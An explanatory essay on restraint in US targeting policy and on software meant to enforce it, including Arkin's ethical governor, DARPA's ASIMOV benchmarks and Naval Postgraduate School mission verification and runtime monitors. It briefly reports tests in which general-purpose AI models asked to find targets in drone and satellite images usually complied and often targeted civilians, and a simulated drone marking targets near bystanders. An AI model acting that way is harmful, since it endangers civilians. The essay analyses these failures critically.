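The administration stated its preference for capture as policy. In practice, this policy came close to the rule that Goodman and the ICRC find in the law of war, and went further by requiring officials to consider capture before they approved a strike. The feasibility test still gave them wide discretion. A raid in a remote part of Yemen would risk the lives of raiders and perhaps villagers, so an official could usually find a reason to prefer a drone.

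The guidance did not define "near certainty" as a numerical probability. Even if it had said 95%, nobody would have known how to calculate the chance that a compound held an unseen child. In January 2015 a US drone strike near the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. The White House said that, after hundreds of hours of surveillance, officials had been nearly certain no civilians were there. Al-Qaeda had kept the two men out of sight, so more hours of the same surveillance might not have revealed them.

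The standard was still demanding in that doubt counted against a strike. An attacker who had taken all feasible precautions but still had some doubt about civilians nearby normally had to wait under the 2013 policy, whereas the law allows a strike in that situation if the expected harm is not excessive.

### Loosening the limits after 2017

The first Trump administration relaxed the rules in Afghanistan in 2017. Defense Secretary James Mattis told Congress that US aircraft no longer had to find the enemy near coalition or Afghan forces before attacking. The Diplomat's *With Relaxed Restrictions, More Civilians Died in Air Strikes in Afghanistan* (2020) reported a study by Brown University's Costs of War project, which found that civilian deaths from international air strikes rose by about 330% between 2016 and 2019. The project attributed the rise to the looser rules. The US military called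 the study "one-sided", according to an AFP report in Courthouse News.

Civilian deaths rose a little more than fourfold, but the number of weapons the US Air Force dropped rose more than fivefold, from about 1,300 in 2016 to about 7,400 in 2019, so civilian deaths per weapon did not increase. The looser rules probably harmed civilians mostly by permitting more strikes. A force that removes a limit on when it may attack could therefore kill far more people even if it keeps the same precautions for each attack.

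For counterterrorism, the administration first designated parts of Yemen and Somalia as areas of active hostilities, so the 2013 standard no longer applied there. Later in 2017 it replaced the standard. The new principles dropped the requirement of an imminent threat to Americans and gave commanders more freedom to choose targets. They kept near certainty about civilians as the general rule but allowed exceptions. In 2021, President Joe Biden's officials reviewed the plans for particular countries and found that the plans often kept near certainty for women and children but required only "reasonable certainty" for adult men. The area designations and the lower standard for men had removed much of the protection, even though near certainty remained the general rule.

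Biden restored stricter limits on strikes and raids outside conventional battlefields in October 2022. The Trump administration withdrew them in early 2025, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave commanders more authority to order such operations and widened the range of people they could target. No treaty or statute prevented these changes, because presidents had set the limits as policy.

Hegseth objects to such restraint in principle. In a 2024 book he recounts telling his platoon in Iraq to ignore a military lawyer's advice on when they could shoot a man carrying a rocket launcher. Speaking to generals and admirals in September 2025, he rejected "stupid rules of engagement" and promised to "untie the hands" of American troops. His objection partly matches the complaints from Afghanistan, where soldiers sometimes faced added rules that no senior commander had intended. But Petraeus removed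 those additions and kept the general limit on civilian harm, while Hegseth sees the limits themselves as the problem.

The Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm has also weakened. It was a response to errors such as the Kabul drone strike of August 2021, which killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after US forces mistook an aid worker's car for a bomb. As with Farah, the military's investigation found no breach of the law of war. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved an action plan in 2022 that placed specialists in military commands and set up a centre to study civilian protection.

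CNA's *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large Scale Combat Operations* (2024) divides this work into four functions: finding out where civilians are, mitigating harm to them, assessing harm after an attack, and responding to it. CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military, argues that mitigation differs from restraint. Better information can even permit more force, since a commander who knows that a building is empty can attack it sooner. That argument might have appealed to a secretary who wanted fewer restrictions, but in 2025 the Pentagon moved to close the programme's office and the centre. Congress established the centre in law, so the department cannot formally abolish it alone, but it can leave the centre with few staff and little to do.

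### Restrictions that a machine could apply and those that need judgment

Some of these restrictions are stated as numbers, places or lists, and others require judgment. The first kind leaves less to interpret, but someone still has to supply the facts needed to apply it.

| Restriction | How it is stated | What someone must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| No fire into mosques or historical sites (2009) | List of places | Whether self-defence justifies an exception |
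| Ban on Afghan requests for air strikes in residential areas (2013) | Place | Where a residential area ends |
| Visual identification of targets (Cole and colleagues) | Listed method | Whether the thing seen is the right target |
| Casualty limit | Number | How many people are there |
| No civilians present before a strike (2010) | Number, zero | Whether anyone is out of sight |
| Near certainty of no civilian harm (2013) | Degree of confidence | How sure is sure enough |
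| Capture unless it is not feasible (2013) | Preference | What risk to the raiders is acceptable |
| Weigh air support against the long-term cost of civilian deaths (2009) | Balance of costs | Almost everything |

President Hamid Karzai banned Afghan forces from requesting air strikes in residential areas after a NATO strike killed ten civilians in February 2013. His ban is perhaps the easiest of these rules to put into software, since a map of residential areas changes fairly slowly. The mosque rule is nearly as simple, except when the enemy fires from a mosque. The requirement that no civilians be present is harder, because a sensor that cannot see through a roof may miss the people under it. Petraeus's order dealt with that problem by prohibiting fire when a commander could not assess the risk. Without such a default, a machine might treat a lack of evidence of civilians as permission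 to fire.

The self-defence exception is harder to transfer to autonomous weapons. In Afghanistan it allowed troops to break almost every other restriction when their lives were in danger. The owner of an unmanned machine could omit the exception and accept the loss of the machine. But a machine escorting soldiers would need the exception, which requires judging whether an attack on them is imminent and whether withdrawal would be enough to protect them.

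Boddens Hosang expects armies may eventually need rules of engagement for particular weapons, in place of rules addressed mainly to the people operating them. GCSP's *Rules of Engagement as Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024) similarly proposes using rules of engagement to govern military AI. McChrystal's directive would be difficult to convert into rules for a weapon. The places and lists in it could be programmed into the weapon's settings, but he expected "even the most junior soldiers" to understand why he had imposed them, and he relied on that understanding in situations his instructions didn't cover.

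## Writing restraint into software: Ronald Arkin's ethical governor

Many of ISAF's restrictions relied on soldiers who could read an order and work out what its author wanted. Ronald Arkin, the roboticist whose praise of autonomous weapons Wood used to argue against lethal ones, has tried to write such restrictions as code. In 2009 Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan of the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype "ethical governor", a program that stops an armed robot from firing if the shot would break the law of war or the rules of engagement. The US Army Research Office funded the work, and the team tested the prototype in simulation.

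### Between the decision and the weapon

The name comes from James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running within safe limits. A robot's ordinary control software chooses its next action, including whether to fire. Arkin's governor sits between that software and the weapon. For the tests, the team set the control software to attack every enemy it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor.

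Whenever the control software proposes to fire, the governor turns sensor readings, maps and mission orders into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is near a medical facility" or "the target is inside the kill zone" (an area where the mission allows attacks). It then checks these statements against its constraints, which are either prohibitions or obligations. Each constraint has a logical formula, a plain-language explanation, a note of its origin in the law or the rules of engagement, and a switch that turns it on or off.

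One prohibition reads "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark". A target is "discriminated" once the system has identified it with at least the certainty the mission's planners require. If both conditions are true, the robot may not fire.

The whole test for firing can be put in one line, where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not":

D ∧ ¬F₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Fₙ ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₘ) ∧ P

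D means that the system has identified the target with enough certainty. Each F is a prohibition, each O is an obligation, and P means that the governor has found a proportionate way to attack. If any prohibition is true, the robot holds its fire. It also holds its fire if no obligation is true, even against a lawful target.

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argue in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that a robot should need an obligation to attack as well as permission, because a commander who has to tell it in advance which targets it must attack accepts responsibility for those attacks. One of the prototype's obligations was "Enemy convoys must be engaged", which gives a robot no reason to spare a convoy that a soldier might have let go.

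A prohibition blocks fire only when the evidence shows that its conditions hold. If the map leaves out a cemetery, the system evaluates the statement about a cultural landmark as false, and the robot may fire. A default like Petraeus's would need its own constraint, triggered by missing information.

### Turning rules into constraints

The team labelled the cultural-landmark prohibition as law of war, but it is stricter than the law. The law protects cultural property from attack, and the proportionality rule limits damage to nearby civilian objects. Neither makes fighters immune from attack just for being near a monument. Someone had to reduce a long legal text to "within proximity" and choose a distance, and this created restraint beyond the law, probably unintentionally.

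Arkin, Wagner and Duncan place great responsibility on whoever writes the rules of engagement for a robot and on whoever translates them into a form it can use. They want the military to verify and test the results before using the system. They note that badly worded rules have already contributed to soldiers' deaths and to violations of the law.

In a paper published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2017), Arkin gives four reasons why ethical rules are hard to translate into software. The rules are usually abstract, their conditions are open to interpretation, the actions they call for are vague, and they often conflict in particular cases. A kill zone avoids most of these problems because it is a boundary on a map. McChrystal's instruction to weigh air support against civilian deaths has all four problems.

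The governor also protects legal rules from change more than it protects extra restraint. It stores constraints from the law of war in long-term memory, which nobody can change without two people's permission. It stores each mission's rules of engagement in short-term memory, which can be overwritten for the next mission.

### Choosing a weapon and where to release it

Once a target has passed the prohibitions and met an obligation, the governor looks for a way to attack it with limited harm to civilians. The simulated drone could carry a chain gun, Hellfire missiles and two kinds of 500-pound bomb. The search has four steps:

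1. Take the weapon that is most effective against the target.
2. Go through the release positions from which it would neutralise the target, and discard any that break a prohibition.
3. Estimate the harm from each remaining position and keep the one with the least.
4. If that harm is acceptable given the target's importance, use that weapon and position. Otherwise try the next most effective weapon, and hold fire if none is left.

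The team invented the figures for each weapon. Against a small convoy, the chain gun was rated 2% effective, the Hellfire missile 20% and one of the bombs 90%. The radius within which civilians might be hurt was 1 foot for the gun, 20 feet for the missile and 2,000 feet for the bomb.

For step four, the governor used a table that set the collateral damage allowed for each level of target importance, from 1 to 5. Level 1 allowed none, level 2 allowed low damage, levels 3 and 4 allowed medium damage, and level 5 allowed high damage. These values were also hypothetical, but the table had no ceiling at level 5, so a planner who rated a target at 5 in effect removed the limit on civilian harm. The law, by contrast, prohibits "excessive" harm however valuable the target is.

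The search also stops at the first weapon that passes. If the bomb's harm is acceptable, the governor never checks whether a missile would harm fewer people. Article 57 would require that comparison where feasible.

### The cemetery and the convoy

In one simulation, the drone finds a group of enemy fighters at a funeral inside a kill zone. The team loosely based this scenario on a 2006 event in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The control software orders an attack, but the governor classifies the cemetery as a cultural landmark, blocks the shot and reports which constraint it applied.

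In the other simulation, an enemy convoy stops between a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a taxi to the south. The governor has an obligation to attack convoys and no prohibition applies to this one, so it searches for a way to strike, starting with a bomb. It rejects positions that would damage the hospital, because a prohibition protects medical facilities, and positions that would hit the apartment building, because the harm would be too great. It selects a position that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi.

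An army with a casualty limit of zero would have had to try the Hellfire next or let the convoy go. The result also depends heavily on how important the convoy is. The team rates targets in the area at level 2 in its set-up, but calls their importance "moderate" in its account of this scenario. If moderate means level 3, the table allows medium damage instead of low.

Both simulations show that the governor's logic works when its inputs are correct. They are weak evidence of how it would perform on a battlefield, because the designers placed the hospital, the taxi and the fighters, and the governor had correct information about all of them.

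### Signing for the mission and overriding the governor

A program called the responsibility advisor makes the operator accept responsibility for a mission before it begins. The operator enters their name, military ID number and the date of their last training, then picks a mission that a superior has approved. The advisor shows the obligations in plain language, and the operator has to accept them one at a time. After each one, the advisor shows news reports of related cases. It then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator types their name to authorise the mission.

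In the feasibility test, a member of the research team played a new user. The advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions for the funeral mission and for another based on video of an Apache helicopter crew that was told to kill a wounded man. The test didn't show whether operators would read the screens, and people who click through the same warnings every day may well stop reading them.

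During a mission, the operator can override the governor in either direction. One person can make the system hold fire immediately, without first reading an explanation. Two authorised people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, must confirm any override that allows the system to fire against a prohibition. The operator must also acknowledge each constraint that the shot would violate, and the system reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues do not recommend this second kind of override, and suggest that it may be wise to leave it out of the design so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

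The override in Arkin's design is an exclusive-or, so it reverses the governor's current decision. This is risky if implemented literally. Suppose an operator switches on the override to stop an attack, and the governor then detects a hospital and withdraws permission to fire. The override is still on, so it turns "do not fire" into "fire". The two-person check should catch this, but separate commands to fire and to hold would be safer.

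### The ethical adaptor

The governor acts before an attack. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, add an "ethical adaptor" that reacts afterwards, by taking weapons away from a robot that has caused more harm than it predicted. It keeps a running score, which they call guilt, though they stress that the robot feels nothing. Leaving aside two adjustable terms that do not affect their example, each attack adds

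a × (σ₁β₁ + σ₂β₂ + σ₃β₃ + σ₄β₄)

The four β terms measure friendly casualties, civilian casualties, civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance allowed, and structural damage beyond what it allowed. Each σ is a weight, and a is a scaling factor that falls as the mission becomes more important. Each class of weapon has a threshold, and the adaptor disables the class once the score passes it. The most destructive classes have the lowest thresholds.

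In their simulation, an unmanned helicopter bombs an enemy unit after estimating that the strike will cause no civilian harm. Ground forces then find two dead civilians, and the helicopter's sensors detect a badly damaged building. The weights are 1 for each civilian casualty, 50 for underestimating casualties by one level and 25 for underestimating damage by one level, and the scaling factor is 0.75. The score rises by 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75, which disables the bombs. The helicopter attacks a second target with Hellfires and kills more civilians than estimated, which raises the score to its maximum of 100. The helicopter then cannot use any weapon until an operator overrides the adaptor or someone reviews the mission, though it can still do reconnaissance.

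The adaptor's restraint goes beyond the law, since an attacker who makes an honest mistake may normally keep fighting with the same weapons. It mainly penalises bad predictions. A civilian death that the robot predicted adds at most one point, whereas a single friendly casualty has infinite weight and disables all its weapons at once. The same bombing would have added 77 points on a mission of low importance and 38.5 on one of high importance, so the robot keeps its weapons longest on the missions that matter most to commanders. Arkin and colleagues describe all these numbers as arbitrary placeholders, and an army could choose others. The adaptor would still need somebody to count the dead, and without the ground forces the two civilians might never have been included in the score.

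### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a militant commander, who is a lawful target, is staying at a farmhouse. Planners have three options, and every number here is invented.

| Option | Chance of success | Expected civilian deaths | Expected deaths among own troops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb the house | 95% | 4 | 0 |
| Fire a missile at his car | 80% | 1 | 0 |
| Raid the house and capture him | 70% | 0.5 | 0.1 |

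In this example, all three are assumed to be lawful. The commander is important enough that four deaths would not be excessive, and Article 57 does not rule out the bomb because it has a better chance of success. The permitted set is then {bomb, missile, raid}, and a governor that tries the most effective weapon first would choose the bomb.

The army now adds a limit of two expected civilian deaths, written as the prohibition "ExpectedCivilianDeaths > 2". This rules out the bomb, so the permitted set is {missile, raid}.

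Next the army adds a preference for capture, written as "AttackIsLethal AND CaptureIsFeasible", and must define "feasible". If capture is feasible whenever the chance of success is at least 60% and the expected deaths among the raiders are no more than 0.2, the raid qualifies, the missile is forbidden and the permitted set is {raid}. If the army lowers the limit on expected deaths to 0.05, capture is no longer feasible and the missile is allowed again, even though nothing about the farmhouse has changed.

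The two restrictions can also conflict. Suppose the raiders would have to pass through a crowded market, raising the raid's expected civilian deaths to three. The casualty limit now forbids the raid. But capture still counts as feasible under the original test, which covers only success and the raiders' safety, so the missile is forbidden too. The governor permits neither and the commander gets away, although the army would presumably have preferred the missile. To prevent this, the programmer has to include the casualty limit in the definition of feasible capture.

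Adding prohibitions can only shrink the set of permitted attacks. Extra restraint is therefore fairly safe legally, because the law rarely obliges anyone to attack, but each new rule makes it more likely that no attack will be permitted.

### What the software has to know

The most common objection to the governor is that it relies on the hard part already being solved, which is telling apart fighters, civilians and people who have surrendered. Arkin and colleagues admit that doing this accurately was beyond the state of the art in most situations when they wrote. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin replies that robots should eventually do it better than soldiers, because they will have better sensors and combine more sources of information.

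Machine vision has since improved a great deal, which strengthens this reply for tanks and uniforms, but the reply remains weaker for a man in ordinary clothes whose status depends on what he did yesterday. Good vision also does not ensure restraint. In Vals AI's tests, reported in *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), general-purpose AI models asked to find targets in drone and satellite images usually complied and often targeted civilians.

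Proportionality is a harder problem because better sensors do not solve it. Even a perfect count of the people in a house does not show how many deaths would be justified to kill a particular commander. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) states that no known ethical governor could make the inference needed to judge proportionality. The table in Arkin's prototype is not a counterexample, because people supplied both the importance of the target and the acceptable level of harm.

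Arkin answers by comparing robots with soldiers, who are far from perfect. He cites a 2006 US Army survey in which about 10% of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating civilians, by hitting them or needlessly damaging their property, and fewer than half said they would report a comrade for unethical behaviour. These findings are a good reason to want machines that do not act out of anger, but they have little to do with proportionality. For planned strikes, commanders and their staff usually judge proportionality, and they are not under fire and already use estimates and tables. A governor would have to make these judgements better than they do.

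"Capture if feasible" has no agreed test, and the ICRC and the Israeli court disagree about how much added risk attackers must accept. The question mostly doesn't arise with Arkin's governor, because its weapons can only destroy. Capture becomes an option once a target has surrendered or been wounded, when the robot signals friendly forces to take a prisoner. If a machine made the capture, the captor's safety would no longer be part of the test, but the programmer would still have to decide what chance of success is high enough, how long to wait and how much danger to bystanders to accept.

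Nallur also objects that designers must choose the rules in advance and cannot foresee every situation. The governor holds fire unless an obligation requires it to shoot, which covers some unforeseen situations but not those that match an existing obligation. For example, "Enemy convoys must be engaged" still applies to an enemy convoy carrying prisoners of war unless someone has written an exception.

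### A more modest design

Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott, two Australian researchers, have proposed software that avoids most of these judgements. Their "minimally just" AI would check only for things a weapon should not hit, such as a red cross or red crescent, a protected person or someone surrendering, and call off the attack if it detected one. They contrast it with maximal designs like Arkin's, which are meant to determine whether an attack is right.

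The advantage is that the software never has to weigh lives against military gain or decide that anyone is an enemy. It could help when a missile is already in flight and an ambulance drives into view. A large printed emblem is also much easier to recognise than a civilian. Surrender remains difficult, for the reasons Sparrow gives.

But most civilians do not wear an emblem, so the software would not protect the people in the taxi or a family asleep next door to a target. It also contains neither a casualty limit nor a preference for capture. Where it does apply, it can be stricter than the law. A hospital can lose its legal protection if the enemy uses it to commit harmful acts and ignores a warning, but a weapon that always turns away from a red cross would still spare it. An enemy could exploit this by painting red crosses on ammunition trucks. Unlike using unarmed porters to exploit a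 rule of mercy, that would be unlawful, so the attacker would have grounds for a legal complaint.

Scholz and Galliott's design would probably save fewer lives than a governor that worked as Arkin hopes, but an army could build it sooner. In the 2017 UN paper, Arkin thought battlefield use of ethical software was likely "a decade or two away".

### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

More recent work has concentrated on measuring ethical behaviour. In December 2024 DARPA (2024), the Pentagon's research agency, announced seven contracts under its ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values). The contractors, who include Lockheed Martin, the software company Kitware and the University of New South Wales, will develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how well an autonomous weapon copes with it. They will not build weapons or the algorithms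 that control them. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said at the outset, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

DARPA's *ASIMOV* page defines military operational values as the principles that guide military personnel during operations, and makes adherence to the commander's intent a key part of the programme. A benchmark based on these criteria could test for restraint beyond the law if the commander wanted it. Keller reports in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* that the programme lasts 24 months, so it should be nearly over.

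DARPA promised that the work would be public, and contractors have begun to publish. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) at the University of New South Wales studied how to combine several ethical scores into one. The US Defense Department partly funded their research. Their example compares two scenarios to decide which suits an autonomous weapon better. The weapon averages 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality in the first scenario, and 8 and 10 in the second.

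Which scenario scores higher depends on the weights. One method gives force protection 0.54 and proportionality 0.46, and the first scenario scores higher, by 9.94 to 8.92. Another gives them 0.07 and 0.93, and the second scenario scores higher, by 9.86 to 4.77. Both methods derive the weights from how much the scores vary across simulations, not from a judgement about what matters morally, and the second method gives more weight to whatever differs most from an expert's expectations. Akay and colleagues accept one consequence that seems perverse: casualties should count for less if they are high in every scenario, because they then do not help to tell the scenarios apart.

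A weighted sum also lets a large gain in force protection make up for poor proportionality. Arkin's governor does not let such a gain outweigh a prohibition, and neither does the law once harm is excessive. Akay and colleagues assume a way to measure proportionality and leave finding one to future work.

Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *REBAR*, make more progress by addressing a simpler question. Their DARPA-funded team from Kitware, the University of Pennsylvania and other organisations built a benchmark that runs an autonomous system through many simulated missions. It breaks five broad principles, such as "reliable" and "governable", into 135 things that a computer can check. Each check has a difficulty from 0 to 100, based on conditions such as fog, rain and altitude.

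Diller and colleagues tried it on a simulated drone that searches for targets such as a mobile radar, in 215 set-ups. The drone was good at recognising vehicles and people and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets near civilian bystanders when it should have held back, even in the easier set-ups. They concluded that nobody should deploy the drone where bystanders are likely.

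The drone failed a check for restraint beyond the law, since the law allows some attacks near civilians. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants to verify such restraint, because the benchmark caught a system that did its job well but ignored the limit. It is weaker evidence about whether a drone could obey the limit, because the conditions that Diller and colleagues list for engaging a target cover confidence, repeated sightings and consistent labels, but not bystanders.

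Their scoring can also mislead a buyer who sees only the score, because failing a check can raise it. A system's score is the difficulty of the easiest check it passes. A failed check doesn't count towards the score and instead lowers a separate confidence figure. In one of their examples, a system passes checks of difficulty 30, 80 and 50, and scores 30 with 100% confidence. On the next run it fails the easiest check, so its score rises to 50 and its confidence falls to about 67%.

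## Checking missions before launch: the Naval Postgraduate School's method and the limits of proof

Arkin's governor checks each shot when a robot proposes it, whereas Don Brutzman, Curtis Blais and their colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, check a robot's orders before launch. Their aim, according to *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), is to give commanders confidence that a distant machine will do what they order and not do what they forbid. The arms manufacturer Raytheon funded the work, and Wu is one of its engineers.

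The orders can include restraint beyond the law. In the school's armed missions, for example, a human commander must order lethal force before the machine uses it. Some governments interpret IHL as not requiring this.

### Orders as a chart of goals

The school began working on underwater robots in the early 1990s. Its first, Phoenix, used a form of logical reasoning to decide what to do next. It worked at sea, but the researchers realised that nobody can, in general, prove such a program correct for a given mission. For its successor, Aries, they used a simpler logic with a limited number of steps, and proved the missions correct by checking every possible outcome. Neither robot had ethical constraints in its software.

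In the current method, a mission is a chart of goals, such as searching an area or tracking a ship. Each goal ends in success, failure or an exception. An exception can mean that carrying on would break a constraint. The commander decides in advance what the machine should do after each outcome.

The simplest published mission sends a drone to find a sailor who has fallen overboard. The Naval Postgraduate School lists eight goals for it, three of which are end points. The branches give 29 possible runs from launch to finish, few enough for a person to read. All 29 reach an end point, so the drone can't get stuck in a loop. But if it fails to keep track of the sailor, its orders are to go for pickup instead of resuming the search. That may be deliberate, since the ship is running its own rescue, but checking the logic can't show whether it is what the commander wanted.

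### The pirate mission

In a harder mission, an armed unmanned craft protects a merchant ship from pirates in small boats. The craft finds and follows the boats, warns the pirates, and attacks if they provoke it. A human commander must confirm which vessels are hostile and order any lethal force. Pirates are usually criminals rather than enemy fighters, so the rules of policing would require much of this restraint anyway.

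The mission goes through four steps:

1. Brutzman (2019), in *PiratesSeizingMerchantDefense.xml*, wrote the mission in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language, which has fixed terms for goals and branches. Software then checks that the file follows the rules of the language.
2. Another program translates the file into an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines terms such as "mission", "goal", "constraint" and "vehicle" and how they can relate to each other. The mission becomes a long list of short statements, such as one naming the goal it starts with.
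3. A reasoner, which is a program that works out what follows from a set of statements, looks for contradictions. People can also query the list.
4. Further programs turn the mission into code, and the researchers run it in simulation.

In the Naval Postgraduate School's code for the mission, the warning phase starts with a goal called "Close interaction with pirates, merchant ship". Whether the craft achieves that goal or fails, its next goal is to confirm its authority to act. If an exception occurs, it skips this confirmation and goes to a much later goal.

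Blais and Brutzman (2020) report in *Reasoning and querying examples using Protégé tool with transformed AVCL missions* that the reasoner found two mistakes no other check had found. In each case, a goal was listed as its own next step, so the craft might have repeated it forever. The team corrected both mistakes. Blais and Brutzman also noted that their separate offline check was missing problems and that they still had to find out why.

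These were real errors that a planner could easily overlook in a large chart, but they concerned the order of the steps rather than whom the craft could shoot.

The ban on a goal following itself does not rule out longer loops. The pirate mission needs some, because the craft may have to repeat a task until something changes. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) allows loops with a time limit, which ensures that the mission ends.

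### What the published checks leave out

The Naval Postgraduate School's project website, *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, gives three queries that test the structure of each mission. One lists the goals and their branches, one finds the starting goal, and one looks for goals that follow themselves. The website leaves checking that the necessary ethical constraints are present to future queries.

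This matters most in the school's hardest mission, in which an enemy makes a hospital ship appear to give off a warship's electronic signals. In one version, a swarm of robots immediately attacks the source of the signals, which Brutzman and colleagues call a war crime. In the other, the robots must first identify the ship and a person must authorise lethal force. None of the three queries checks for that authorisation. Someone reading the full list of goals could spot the difference, but both versions could pass a check for loops.

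In the sailor mission, the drone is instructed to watch closely without interfering with the rescue. The Naval Postgraduate School's translated file puts this instruction in a comment, which people can read but a reasoner ignores. The file contains no formal constraints.

A rule that every attack must have a constraint would not solve the problem by itself, because the ontology language treats a missing fact as unknown rather than false. Suppose the rule says that every attack goal has a constraint requiring human approval, and a planner forgets to include one. The reasoner would infer that the constraint exists but hasn't been stated, and would report no error. This is a bad default for checking restraint, and it resembles the governor's weakness with cemeteries missing from its map. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that the language can fill gaps in this way, and were exploring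 another tool, SHACL, to avoid it.

They also make a much stronger claim, that the method can show that no possible run of a mission breaks a constraint. The claim depends on the machine being able to recognise when it is about to break one. In the Naval Postgraduate School's ontology, that ability follows from a list of the vehicle's features. If a planner records that a drone has a camera and that the camera can measure whether someone is surrendering, the reasoner concludes that the drone can identify surrender, even if the camera system is wrong half the time.

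The method also assumes that the mission plan has already settled any conflicts between rules. *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution* (2025) argues that designers cannot remove all such conflicts through training or better rules, because constraints can combine in too many new ways. The exception branch helps, since a commander can use it to make the machine stop and await orders. Stopping is fairly safe for a drone still looking for pirates, but less so for one defending a ship already under attack.

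### Proof, testing and monitors

Modern weapons that recognise people generally rely on a trained model, which is software that has learned from examples and has no short chart of branches to check. For example, a drone with orders never to fire at a person who is surrendering might use a trained model to search its camera images for signs of surrender.

A proof can cover the drone's decision logic. It could show that no branch leads to an attack on a person whom the model has reported as surrendering, in any possible run, including those no tester thought of. But the guarantee would apply only to people the model had reported as surrendering. If the model mistakes raised hands for a raised rifle, the drone can shoot a surrendering soldier while still following the proven logic.

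Testing can cover the whole system, with the camera, model, logic and weapon working together. It can expose the recognition errors that the proof leaves out and estimate how often they happen, but it can't show that an error will never happen. Its results apply only to conditions like those in the tests.

A runtime monitor is separate software that watches the system as it operates and blocks forbidden actions, as Arkin's governor does. Monitors are good at enforcing limits on area, time or the number of shots, because these depend on a position, a clock or a counter, and the monitor doesn't have to interpret what a person is doing. An enemy could still mislead the monitor by faking satellite signals.

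A monitor that has to recognise surrender can be no more reliable than its ability to recognise it. If it relies on the drone's model, it will repeat that model's mistakes. Suppose instead that it has its own camera and model, and that each model misses one surrender in 100. If the misses are unrelated, both models will miss the same surrender only once in 10,000. But if fog causes nearly all the misses, the models will usually fail together, and the rate at which both miss could stay close to one in 100.

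Brutzman and colleagues consider AI methods unsuitable, for now, for the highest level of mission control. Keeping trained models out of that level makes its logic much easier to prove, but it doesn't make recognition more reliable, and the logic still depends on the recognition model's output.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a system has probability *p* of making an error in each trial. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need so many trials that a system with exactly that error rate would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

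0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

That is about 3,000 trials without a failure. If there is one failure, testers need about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble the conditions of use. 3,000 frames from one video count for little more than a single trial. If only 100 of the 3,000 trials took place in fog, a clean record shows only that the error rate in fog is below about 3%. Testers need about 12,000 trials to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 separately for clear days, nights, fog and snow, and an enemy can still do something that none of those trials covered.

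Even a system with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 would make about ten errors in 10,000 encounters.

Simulation makes it practical to run large numbers of trials. The Naval Postgraduate School's method calls for massive testing in realistic virtual environments, followed by field trials, before commanders approve a machine as qualified. Brutzman and colleagues propose four levels of qualification, from recovering a sailor near the ship to using force while an enemy is trying to deceive the machine. This gradual approach is sensible, but simulated trials are useful evidence about surrender only if the simulated soldiers look and move enough like real ones.

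Finding a fault usually takes far fewer trials than showing that there isn't one. Diller and colleagues needed only 215 simulated set-ups to discover that their drone often marked targets near bystanders. If the drone had held back in all 215, they could have concluded only that its error rate was below about 1.4%.

Language models are harder to test thoroughly, because people can word the same order in countless ways and a model may respond differently to each. In tests by Vals AI, general-purpose models often targeted civilians, which is good evidence that nobody should assume such models will show restraint by default. If a model did show restraint with one wording, that would be weaker evidence that it would do so with another.

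A language model can also help test a mission. In December 2020 Jon Cefalu, a programmer working with the school's project, connected the pirate mission to AI Dungeon, a text adventure game based on the language model GPT-3. The group used the game's responses to explore how the scenario might develop. The school describes some of the responses as "outlandish", which can be useful because planners may not think of such events themselves. But these invented events can't show how often a real craft would make a mistake.

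### Why rare surrenders are hard to detect

Surrender adds another difficulty, because most of the enemy fighters a weapon meets may not be surrendering. In an invented example, drones encounter 10,000 fighters, of whom 100 are surrendering. The model correctly classifies 95% of those 100 as surrendering, but it also wrongly classifies 5% of the other fighters as surrendering.

| | Model reports surrender | Model reports no surrender | Total |
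|---|---|---|---|
| Surrendering | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Not surrendering | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Of the 590 reported surrenders, 95 (about 16%) are real. If the drones hold fire on everyone reported as surrendering and attack everyone else, they spare 495 fighters who are not surrendering and attack five who are.

A commander who sees that five out of six reports are false may want a stricter model. Suppose engineers cut false reports to 0.5% of lawful attacks, but the model then recognises only 70% of surrenders. False reports fall from 495 to about 50, so most reports are real, but the drones attack 30 surrendering people instead of five. An army that kept the original setting would give up 5% of its lawful attacks to protect those 25 additional people.

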